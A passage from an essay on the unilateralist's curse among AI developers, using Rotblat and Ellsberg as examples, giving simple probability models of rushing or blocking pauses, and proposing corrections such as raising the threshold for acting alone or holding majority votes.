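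Joseph Rotblat's case fits this pattern. When he realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, he first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British bomb project. Other physicists may have had the same idea and kept quiet. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

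The curse can also prevent a pause, because any one participant can block a pause that needs everyone's agreement. With five participants who each have a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good pause, it fails 58% of the time. One mistaken developer is therefore enough either to start a rush or to prevent a pause. A developer that mistakenly pauses alone does much less harm, because the others can still build the technology.

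Once one developer speeds up, the others have more reason to fear falling behind, even if the first was wrong about the window. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, which encourages developers to loosen them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a wider retreat in July, though this doesn't prove that others were copying Anthropic. Developers can also follow each other towards caution. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones.

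People can correct for the curse without talking to each other. Each should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, since their own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the project's value at above 1, instead of above zero. The chance that someone starts the harmful project then falls from 50% to 9%, while a project with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse doesn't afflict every group of agents as such. A developer who fears a closing window would apply the correction by asking why equally well-informed rivals aren't hurrying.

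A majority vote would also help, but the choice of voters matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI developers would have the same bias.

Some critics defend people who act alone, as the title of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* suggests. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such people may have done more good than harm, because strong pressure to conform held most others back. AI developers are under the opposite pressure, because investors pay them to move quickly. A developer who hurries alone therefore needs much less courage than Ellsberg did, and there is less reason to expect that too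 few will hurry.
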